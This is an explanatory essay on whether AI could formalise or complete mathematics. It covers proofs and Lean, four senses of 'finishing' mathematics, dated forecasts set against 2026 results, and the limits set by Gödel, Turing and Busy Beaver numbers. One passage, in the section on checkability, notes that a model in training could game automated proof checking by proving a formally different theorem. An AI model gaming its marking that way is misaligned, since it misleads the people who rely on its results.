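# Could AI formalise or complete mathematics within a few years, and when is a mathematical problem solved?

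## What would it mean for AI to finish mathematics?

"Finishing" or "solving" mathematics is a loose name for the idea that AI could soon complete the work mathematicians do. The idea spread in 2026, when AI systems began to prove conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. That August, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reported that some people already called mathematics close to solved, and that even mathematicians who thought AI might eventually overtake them disliked the word "solved". Howlett (2026) quotes one start-up's slogan, "Solve math, solve everything", in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*.

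The change came fast. In July 2025, AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked at the time whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (reposted in Willison, 2025). Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the turn to mid-May 2026, when AI started to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude.

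### Axioms, conjectures, theorems and proofs

Axioms are statements that mathematicians accept without proof, such as "every whole number has a next one". A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A proof is a chain of logical steps from axioms, definitions and earlier results to a new statement, which is then called a theorem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), mathematicians spend most of their time looking for the ideas that make a proof work and then turning those ideas into step-by-step deductions.

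Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, about 2,300 years old, has a proof short enough to give whole. Take any finite list of primes $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, multiply them together and add one:

$$N = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + 1.$$

Dividing $N$ by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides $N$. But every whole number above 1 is divisible by some prime, so $N$ must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. Every finite list of primes therefore leaves out at least one, so there are infinitely many primes. $N$ need not be prime itself. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of these primes is on the list.

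A conjecture is a statement that those who propose it believe but have not proved. The twin prime conjecture, which dates from the nineteenth century, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Mathematicians kept finding such pairs in tables of primes, but Euclid's method for proving that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies primes together and adds one, does not produce them. An open problem is any precisely stated question with no known answer, whether or not anyone has a firm belief about it. Mathematicians resolve a conjecture by proving it, disproving it, or showing that the accepted axioms cannot decide it.

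### Journal proofs and formal proofs

The proof above assumes that some prime divides $N$, a gap that most readers will not have minded and that is easy to fill. Take the smallest divisor of $N$ greater than 1. If it were not prime, it would have a smaller divisor greater than 1, which would also divide $N$, and this is impossible because we chose the smallest. Even this argument assumes that a smallest divisor exists, and justifying that requires the axioms for whole numbers.

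Proofs in journals leave out thousands of such steps. The author writes for specialists who can fill them in, cites earlier papers for the rest, and relies on a few referees to catch errors. This usually works, but Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe two cases in which it failed at the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals in the field. In 1994 the *Annals* published a paper on the Busemann–Petty problem, a question about comparing the volumes of solids by their slices. The paper's answer was "no" in every dimension from four upwards, but a 1999 paper proved that the answer in dimension four is "yes". Another *Annals* paper, published in 2004, was retracted only in 2023, although a counterexample to its main result had been found in 2006.

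*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has too many steps to check by hand, so people use a proof assistant, which is software with its own precise language for definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step. If every step passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

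Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, dates from 2017. Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales, and any new proof can cite any of them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. It also includes Euclid's theorem, stated without the word "infinitely": for every whole number $n$ there is a prime at least as large as $n$.

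Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into this kind of code, used to be slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI took over much of this work. That spring, Taylor, who had attended about ten hours of classes on Lean, worked with collaborators and language models to formalise two research papers in a month.

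### How language models came to prove theorems

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Early models were bad at mathematics. Ju and Dong recall that OpenAI's GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic. Much of the improvement came from training on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Checking is trivial when the answer is a number, but a proof has no single answer to compare with, which held the method back for a long time. Proof assistants offered a way round this because they accept or reject every step, and so can mark proofs automatically. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further refinement in which developers let a model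 search for proofs, keep the ones that pass the check, and train the next version on them. On miniF2F, a test of formally stated competition and course problems, the results collected in the paper run from 29.2% in 2021 to 99.6% in July 2025, though the systems used very different amounts of computing.

Models such as OpenAI's o1 also began to use extra computing while answering a problem, a shift that Ju and Dong describe. These models can write out their working at length, try an approach, find the flaw and start again. Olympiad results show how much this changed. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together earned a silver-medal score, but only after experts had translated the problems into formal languages. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in ordinary prose, without a proof assistant.

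The latest step was to run many agents at once, each a language model working in a loop with tools and stored notes. One agent may break a theorem into smaller lemmas while others try to prove them and another looks for mistakes. Agents use error messages from Lean to repair failed attempts, and accepted lemmas stay in a shared store. For its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel. Jiang and colleagues report that the agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, and that writing and checking the formal version took another 17 hours.

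### Four claims

People who say that AI will finish mathematics may have any of four things in mind:

1. All published mathematics exists in formal, machine-checked form.
2. The open problems that people care about now all have answers.
3. AI does every part of mathematical work better than any person.
4. No mathematical question is left.

**Claim 1**, which is about the past, would be true once every definition, theorem and proof in the literature had a faithful formal counterpart, with an exception for false theorems. Nobody can formalise a proof of the 1994 Busemann–Petty result, for example, because it is false, and a complete formal record would have to mark it as an error. Mayeux (2026), in *Formalizing All Indexed Mathematics as a Benchmark for General Reasoning*, states the claim as a test for AI, which would have to formalise everything in print and keep the result up to date. MathSciNet,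 the field's main database, lists about 4.5 million publications. Mathlib was never meant to match it, and Mayeux describes Mathlib as a polished and selective library rather than a catalogue. *Towards a Bridge Layer Between Bibliographic and Formalized Mathematical Knowledge* (2026) adds that the journal record gets its authority from peer review, while Mathlib gets its authority from the kernel.

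People also disagree about whether it is enough for a formalisation to be faithful and checked. The Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Hales describes, aims to put "all known math into formal code". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also want nearly everything formalised, but in libraries that mathematicians can use to do more mathematics, and they consider a poor formalisation worse than none. Code that passes the kernel but is never used again would fall short of their standard, even though it would meet the project's stated aim. Unless stated otherwise, claim 1 below means the weaker version, which requires only that the formalisation be faithful and checked.

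Claim 1 could come true without resolving a single open problem. There is already a small example. For about twenty years, people who work on formalisation measured their progress against a list of 100 well-known theorems. The last one missing was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, had proved it in the 1990s. Xena's *FLT* (2026) records that Anthropic completed the list by formalising a proof in September 2026. Avigad and colleagues point out that the theorem had not seriously been in doubt.

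**Claim 2** needs a list of problems and a date, because mathematicians pose new problems all the time. One could take the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, or a much longer collection, and ask when the last one will be solved. The choice of list matters, since the Grothendieck–Katz p-curvature conjecture, which Litt is obsessed with, would appear on far fewer lists than the Riemann hypothesis. A disproof counts as an answer, and so does a proof that the accepted axioms cannot settle the question.

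Open problems can be solved before their proofs are formalised. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and only around 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Any correct proof among the rest is progress towards claim 2, but it also adds to the mathematics that must be formalised for claim 1 to hold.

**Claim 3** compares AI with people, so whether it is true depends on what mathematical work includes. Jiang and colleagues describe research as choosing questions, developing definitions and conjectures, finding arguments, and communicating results so that others can build on them. Claim 3 would be true if AI beat the best people at each of these. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a narrower claim after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Quanta Magazine's *Is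 AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". That covers finding arguments but not the other activities. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then joined OpenAI, went further and told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do.

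The word "currently" matters there because what counts as mathematics may change. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg predicted in 2014 that if machines took over what counts as research, mathematicians would reclassify it as computation. Yu Deng, another of the 2026 Fields medallists, expects something similar. He thinks people will supply new theories and AI the technical details, and that more work will count as technical detail as AI improves. If mathematics means whatever machines cannot yet do, claim 3 is false by definition. To be testable, it has to refer to a fixed set of tasks, such as those that mathematicians do today. A kernel can check proofs, but people have to judge some of the other work, such as whether a definition is fruitful or an explanation is clear. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the discovery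 of the future will be a formal proof, an important conjecture or an explanatory argument, and leaves the question to the mathematical community.

If Deng is right, claim 2 could hold without claim 3, because AI could answer every question on today's list while people remained better at inventing the theories that lead to new questions. Claim 3 could also hold without claim 2. AI could outdo every mathematician at everything and still fail to settle some old conjecture because it is too hard for anyone or anything that has tried it. Similarly, chess programs have beaten every human player for about two decades, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position.

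**Claim 4** is much stronger than claim 2, because answers lead to new questions. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. Later mathematicians asked how common primes are among larger numbers, and Bernhard Riemann's work on that question led to the Riemann hypothesis. For claim 4 to be true, this process would have to stop, with a recorded answer to every question that anyone could state precisely.

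Litt has imagined something close to it, a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. In the passage that Understanding AI quotes, mathematicians who enter this library are delighted. They ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or whatever else has occupied them, and keep working until they understand the answer. Litt writes that for them the job is "not even close" to done. The library would also have gaps. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, has some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

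## Who has forecast that AI will soon finish mathematics, and how have such forecasts fared?

People predicted that mathematics would be automated long before any machine could attempt it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?*, Paul Cohen, the only person to have won a Fields Medal for work in logic, reportedly predicted in the 1970s that computers would replace mathematicians "at some unspecified future time". He gave no date, so nobody can score the prediction. Since about 2019, other people have made predictions with dates, some of which have passed.

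Most of the forecasts that give a date make claim 3, that AI will do mathematical work better than any person, or a limited form of claim 2, that AI will answer some of today's open questions. A few concern claim 1. None of the forecasts below goes as far as claim 4.

### Forecasts of a superhuman mathematician

Christian Szegedy, then a deep-learning researcher at Google, told Kevin Buzzard in 2019 that computers would be better than humans within ten years. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, reported the remark in the Lean community's online chat that April. Another member had heard similar claims and was unsure which mattered more, that AI researchers knew more about AI or that they knew less about mathematics. Buzzard (2019) replied that he felt much the same.

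Szegedy later warned of a coming "supermathematician", as Roytburg (2026) recalls in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*. He also bet François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC reasoning tests, that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026, three years sooner than his 2019 remark required. The bet came up in May 2026 on The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026). With a few weeks of the year left, the outcome depends on what a mathematician is supposed to do. If the job is finding proofs, the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence for Szegedy, since no person had managed to prove it. His case would be much weaker if the job also includes choosing problems, since Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions.

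Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, avoided this ambiguity in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay written after the July 2025 Olympiad. Hilton calls an AI vastly superhuman at mathematics if it can formally prove or disprove a problem within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. Hilton considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, between 2029 and 2033, while AI still did most white-collar jobs worse than people. The forecast covers the proof-finding part of claim 3. Even if it came true, claim 2 would not follow, because Hilton expects open problems to range from just out of reach to impossible.

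OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gives some idea of how far AI still has to go. The proof and its formal version together took about 105 hours, some fifty times Hilton's limit. But the problem is harder than any the definition demands, because mathematicians had failed to solve it for much longer than ten years. Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, were doubtful about a similar milestone. In autumn 2025 they gave a 19% chance to *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, which requires AI to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve. The condition in the title voids the bet if artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, comes first.

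In *Forward looking*, An made a less ambitious forecast with an earlier deadline: by the end of 2026, AI systems would both write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician, in ordinary language rather than in Lean. The prediction about writing proofs looks likely to come true, but the one about checking them is harder to assess because it requires comparing AI systems with mathematicians refereeing the same papers.

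Some forecasts were too early. On 2 March 2023 Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers in Sweden, suggested in a panel discussion that AI might write a passable PhD dissertation in mathematics within a couple of years. A computer scientist in the audience found this preposterous and held him to 2 March 2025, but no such dissertation had appeared by then. In May 2026 the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers tried GPT-5.5 Pro on some research questions and judged that one result, which the model found in under two hours, would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a thesis in combinatorics. This was at least fourteen months after the deadline, and a chapter is only part of a thesis. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Häggström explains that his 2023 remark described the early end of what he thought possible. His best guess in May 2026 was that any PhD student in mathematics would be able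 to produce an acceptable thesis in a week within six to twelve months, a period that has only just begun.

Other forecasters allowed about a decade, and their deadlines are still years away. Around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, the research group Epoch AI interviewed several leading mathematicians, including Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist. He reasoned that AI would not overtake people at research within a year but almost certainly would within a hundred, and settled on "about ten years or so". In June 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said that machines would surpass people in mathematics within a decade, according to *The Future of Mathematics* (Miller, 2026).

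AI researchers as a group expected a longer wait, though for something much broader. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a questionnaire kept nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022 to allow comparison. The 2,778 researchers who replied gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the second date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Every possible task includes every mathematical one, so this forecast implies at least an even chance that machines will outperform people at mathematics by 2047, and the researchers could consistently have expected that to happen decades earlier.

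Epoch AI's interviewees also discussed formalisation, which bears on claim 1. Borcherds thought AI was "pretty close" to formalising a great deal of human mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected that within around five years a mathematician might explain a proof to a proof assistant and get help formalising it. Taylor's two papers were formalised with the help of language models in spring 2026, less than two years later. Neither Borcherds nor Tao said when a complete formal record would exist.

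### Forecasts about open problems

Tao made a bolder forecast in 2025, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. He said that within the next few years AI would sweep through the literature and settle thousands of conjectures, including a few high-profile ones. The 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 look like the start of such a sweep. But Tao was too cautious about the most famous problems, which dozens of mathematicians had already spent a long time on. He thought standard techniques and counterexamples would probably not work on them, yet two of the most famous were settled the following year. He also guessed that AI might be able to produce a typical present-day paper automatically in 20 or 30 years, which now looks far too slow.

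Earlier, in the Epoch AI interviews, Tao had doubted that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. AI found major proofs by itself in about half that time. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Tao's doubt still partly holds, because people often choose the problem. In July 2026 Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when one can recover the inputs of a map from its outputs. Roytburg reports that Levent Alpöge, who announced the result, credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the problem to him.

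Buzzard's forecast was further off. When ChatGPT was new, he wondered in *Will computers prove theorems?* whether in ten years someone would be able to type in the Riemann hypothesis, press a button and get a correct proof. He answered, "My guess is no". Even if Claude's proof took more than one press of a button, it came at least six years before the ten years were up, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

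Litt's forecasts show how quickly a careful observer's view could become outdated. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave three-to-one odds, implying a 25% chance that AI would succeed. Litt later said that he expected to lose. Because the bet concerns whole papers of the highest quality, it is closer to claim 3 than a forecast about one conjecture is. He made his "Obviously not" remark about the Riemann hypothesis in July 2025, sixteen months before the proof.

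In January 2026 Litt still thought the models could solve problems at about the level of a contest problem, which a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. He told Epoch AI that within a year they might resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures, meaning ones that somebody had stated in print, cared about and perhaps spent a few hours on. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still reported that no single new result was a world-beating breakthrough. The Erdős result came in May, four months after Litt's forecast.

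The most accurate early forecast came from *A History of the Future*, a scenario that a blogger who signs as L Rudolf L published in February 2025. A comment under *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* quotes the part on mathematics. In the scenario, Google DeepMind solves one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems almost entirely by AI in 2025 or 2026. The system searches through huge numbers of possible proof steps, using language models to guide it and some tricks specific to the field. L Rudolf L was right about the year but wrong about the company. The scenario also has scientists handing over the mathematical part of almost any project to AI, mostly by 2026 and almost entirely by 2027, but solved conjectures cannot confirm this forecast because it is about how people use AI.

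The Millennium problems also attracted betting and forecasting sites, where many people's estimates combine into one figure. On Metaculus, users submit probabilities. clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, set a deadline of July 2025, while isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, left the date open until the end of the decade. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Manifold's version is *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*

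| Event | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1%, from 73 forecasters | Did not happen |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% in November 2025, from 230 forecasters | Happened in September 2026 |
| An independent AI solves one and a journal publishes the proof | 26.8% before 2030, median August 2035, from 18 forecasters | Undecided |
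| Year in which AI solves one | In mid-2025: 31% for 2025–2029, 33% for 2030–2034, headline date March 2034 | 2026 |

Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability given and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". For the 38% forecast it is

$$(1 - 0.38)^2 \approx 0.38.$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so answering 50% would have done better on this question. One event cannot show that 38% was unreasonable, because events with that probability should happen more than a third of the time. The dates are easier to judge, and Manifold's headline date was more than seven years too late.

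These estimates did not reliably improve as new information arrived. When 14 people had answered Metaculus's stricter question, they put the chance of the event happening before 2030 at 39.3%. When 17 had answered, the chance was down to 26.5%, and the median date had moved from December 2033 to December 2035. If a journal publishes one of the 2026 proofs next year and the AI counts as independent, the latest median will be about eight years late. However, a few forecasts can shift the estimate of a group this small.

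### Forecasts from AI companies

Some of the optimists have a commercial interest in AI. Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic, a company that wants to build "mathematical superintelligence". In *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they expected AI to solve major open problems within five to ten years, perhaps including Millennium problems. One of them thought that a person might still solve the next Millennium problem if it happened very soon, and that the one after would "probably be significantly solved by AI", but AI solved both.

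Szegedy now works at Math Inc, whose Gauss system formalises proofs. He and his hosts discussed what was still missing, including better verification and a much larger library of formal mathematics, which is the kind of work his company does. He made his 2019 forecast before he took the job. In May 2026, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expressed a hope, rather than a forecast, that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Nature* that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thought it only a matter of time before AI contributed at the level of the greatest mathematicians, though this sets no deadline.

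Tsimerman has a motive for forecasting "very shortly" besides his employment at OpenAI. He joined the company's safety team and told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity from his Fields Medal to direct people into AI safety. Someone who wants others to prepare for powerful AI has a reason to stress how soon it may come.

Harmonic's founders were too cautious in their forecasts about the Millennium problems, as were the independent mathematicians and the forecasting sites, even though the founders had a financial interest in promising too much. That interest is still a reason to be careful about vaguer promises, such as mathematical superintelligence, because a company can decide for itself what counts as fulfilling them.

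### "We still haven't solved math"

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, spoke against his employer's interest when he responded, "We still haven't solved math" (quoted in Alberto, 2026). He wrote that Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", and that OpenAI had tried it on other major problems without success "(yet)". That success came about five weeks later, with the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof doesn't affect Brown's remark about new branches and conjectures, which concerns claim 3 and would stand even if AI answered every question on today's lists. Alberto, who took AI's progress very seriously, expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2027, which was also too late.

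*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published the same month on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes a similar case in more detail. Its two authors sort AI's results to that point into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. The Jacobian counterexample was very hard to find but quick to check. For the Erdős problem about distances, the model used algebraic number theory, whose experts had no particular reason to work on the question. The essay calls these results relatively low-hanging fruit because none required an extensive new theory.

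The essay disagrees with the optimists less than its title suggests. The authors are confident that AI will one day be capable of such creativity. They do not know whether that will take months, years or decades, but they guess "sooner rather than later". They deny that mathematics is finished now, but give almost no reason to think that it will stay unfinished for long.

### The argument from checkability

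Forecasts about particular open problems mostly erred by being too late, often by several years. Forecasts about a whole job, such as writing a thesis or being a superhuman mathematician, came out too early or remain in dispute. The main argument for fast progress would predict this difference, since it rests on how easily a program can mark the work. Hilton's version has four premises:

1. A program can tell cheaply whether an answer or a formal proof is correct.
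2. Where such marking exists, as in board games and video games, AI has become superhuman after relatively little research.
3. AI can generate enough new problems, in small steps of difficulty, to go on training itself.
4. AI can translate ordinary mathematics into formal language reliably enough that a model in training cannot easily cheat the marking.

If these hold, developers can turn computing power into mathematical ability, both in training and in the search for a particular proof. Suppose that a model has probability $p$ of proving a statement in one attempt. In $N$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

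$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a million attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof. The checker makes this useful because it can find that proof among more wrong ones than any mathematician would have time to read. In January, Litt similarly guessed that existing models could resolve some mildly interesting conjectures if they had a million tries. But if $p$ is one in a trillion, a million attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of success. To do better, developers have to improve the attempts themselves, through training or by letting agents build on each other's partial results.

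The comparison with games is weaker than the point about checking. Hinton bases his ten-year forecast on the argument that mathematics, like chess and Go, is a closed system with strict rules and clear objectives. But chess and Go are finite, while mathematics has no limit on the range or depth of its problems, as Live Science points out. A game also always ends, so a program learns something from each one, and playing against a copy of itself gives it an opponent of the right strength. A failed search for a proof, however, may mean that the statement is false, that the proof is too hard, or that the program gave up too soon. Generated problems therefore have to provide the right level of difficulty, as the opponent does in a game.

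Hilton recognised that a fixed collection of human problems cannot take a system far beyond human ability. He thought progress might therefore slow for a while, although he would not have bet on it. It did not slow in 2026. The expense was not always enormous either. According to Alberto, OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges customers. That figure covers only problems that were solved, and Brown's remark shows that the model failed to solve others.

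The need for formal language is the most doubtful premise, though the argument partly holds without it. A commenter on Hilton's essay guessed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the 2025 Olympiad standard by teaching AI to check informal proofs robustly. Hilton agreed that formalisation had probably not driven those results. He still expected it to matter later, because there are no human reference answers once a model goes beyond what people can do. But the kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what was intended, so a model in training could earn credit for proving the wrong theorem.

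The four premises, even if true, are about finding proofs. Another commenter, who had talked to mathematicians, replied that the bottleneck is often deciding what to prove, and that no program can verify that choice the way it can verify a proof. Buzzard made the same point to Roytburg, complaining that machines' questions were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". He noted that the Riemann hypothesis is named after the person who posed it. Hilton concedes that he finds it hard to see how a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting.

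Two of Buzzard's three complaints seem fixable by checking. A strong prover can spend a few minutes on each new conjecture and discard any that it proves or refutes in that time. Machines also seem able to suggest worthwhile questions. Evan Chen, an Olympiad expert interviewed by Epoch AI, thought that language models would be very good at generating conjectures because they can connect fields whose specialists rarely meet. In work published in 2021, the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby and colleagues used a DeepMind system to find a conjecture linking two areas of topology. Their first version was wrong because it omitted a quantity that the system had already detected but they had dismissed as noise.

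There is no quick test for whether a question is boring. People have to judge that, sometimes only after others have spent years working on it, so the feedback for training is slow and scarce. In his essay, Hilton finds it plausible that on tasks where feedback is expensive and slow, AI will lag behind its performance in mathematics by two to five years or more, although he had ordinary jobs in mind. If choosing good problems is such a task, then by his reasoning AI would outdo mathematicians at proving theorems some years before it outdid them at deciding which theorems to look for.

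## Can mathematics be completed even in principle?

Nobody could write down an answer to every mathematical question, because there are infinitely many. For example, we can ask of every whole number whether it is prime. The number of provable statements also grows quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) start with $k$ statements, join every pair with "and", then repeat this with the results. Ignoring small factors, there are $k^{2^j}$ statements after $j$ rounds, so ten statements become about $10^{32}$ after five. The example is deliberately trivial, and the statements it produces would not be worth reading.

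Claim 4 is more interesting if it is about a method for answering questions rather than an archive of answers. People can already determine whether any given number is prime by following one simple procedure. Perhaps a similar procedure could work for all of mathematics.

### Hilbert's programme

David Hilbert, a leading German mathematician, hoped that mathematics could be completed. In 1900 he published a list of 23 problems and insisted that mathematicians could settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that no solution of the required kind exists. In the 1920s he turned this conviction into a research programme. Mathematicians would write all of mathematics in a formal system and then prove, using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the system never leads to a contradiction. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes completeness, the requirement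 that every statement be provably true or provably false, as a key part of the vision. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann also asked for an algorithm, a mechanical procedure that always finishes with the right answer, to decide whether a statement follows from given axioms. Logicians still call this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem".

On 7 September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, the 24-year-old Gödel mentioned that he could prove incompleteness. The next day, in the same city, Hilbert ended a speech with the words "We must know. We shall know." Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is why Litt's imaginary library has gaps, where the axioms can neither prove nor disprove a statement. His second theorem shows that no consistent system to which the first applies can prove its own consistency, which undermined the other half of Hilbert's programme.

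Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that the decision problem has no solution either. To do so, Turing had to define what a mechanical procedure is. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine that has finitely many internal conditions, now called states, and reads one square of a paper tape at a time.

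### Programs that never stop

The simplest way to see why both results hold is to ask whether a given program ever stops. This can be hard to answer. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that there is no such number, so anyone who knew whether the program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

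Suppose that somebody had a program $H$ that always correctly reports whether a program $P$ stops on a given input. A later simplification of Turing's argument shows that $H$ cannot exist:

1. Write a program $D$ that takes the code of any program $P$ and asks $H$ whether $P$ stops when its input is its own code.
2. If $H$ answers "it stops", $D$ loops forever. If $H$ answers "it runs forever", $D$ stops.
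3. Run $D$ on its own code. If $D$ stops, $H$ must have answered that it runs forever. If $D$ runs forever, $H$ must have answered that it stops. Either way $H$ is wrong.

This also gives a form of Gödel's theorem. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that is strong enough to follow a program step by step. If a program stops, $T$ can prove it by writing out the whole run. Suppose $T$ could also prove that a program runs forever whenever it does. Then we could find out whether $P$ stops by running it while checking all possible proofs in $T$ in order of length. Eventually, either $P$ would stop or we would find a proof that it never stops. That proof would be correct, because if $P$ actually stopped, $T$ could prove that too and would contradict itself. But this procedure would do the job of $H$, which is impossible, so at least one program runs forever without $T$ being able to prove it.

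bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* has a more direct construction, in which a machine $M$ searches the theorems of $T$ for one particular formula, "$M$ never stops". If $M$ found it, $M$ would stop, and $T$ would have proved something false. So if $T$ proves only true statements, $M$ runs forever and $T$ cannot prove that it does. One can add "$M$ never stops" to $T$ as a new axiom, but the same construction then produces another machine for the enlarged system.

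Even if $T$ is consistent, it could prove that some program stops when that program actually runs forever. Gödel's original proof therefore assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

### Busy Beaver numbers

Incompleteness can seem remote when the only examples are statements about themselves. The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, leads to it through a question about small machines. Take Turing machines whose tape holds only 0s and 1s. For each state and each symbol, the instructions either stop the machine or tell it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A machine with $n$ states has $2n$ such instructions, and there are $4n+1$ possibilities for each, so there are $(4n+1)^{2n}$ machines. Start each one on a tape of 0s. Some stop and others run forever. $BB(n)$ is the largest number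 of steps taken by any that stop:

$$BB(n) = \max\{\text{steps taken by } M : M \text{ has } n \text{ states and stops}\}.$$

The first four values of $BB$ are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 the online collaboration bbchallenge proved that $BB(5) = 47{,}176{,}870$ and checked the proof in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, although many are equivalent. The collaborators had to show that every machine still running after 47,176,870 steps would never stop.

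No program can compute $BB(n)$ for every $n$. Anyone with such a program could tell whether an $n$-state machine halts by running it for $BB(n)$ steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. This would solve the halting problem.

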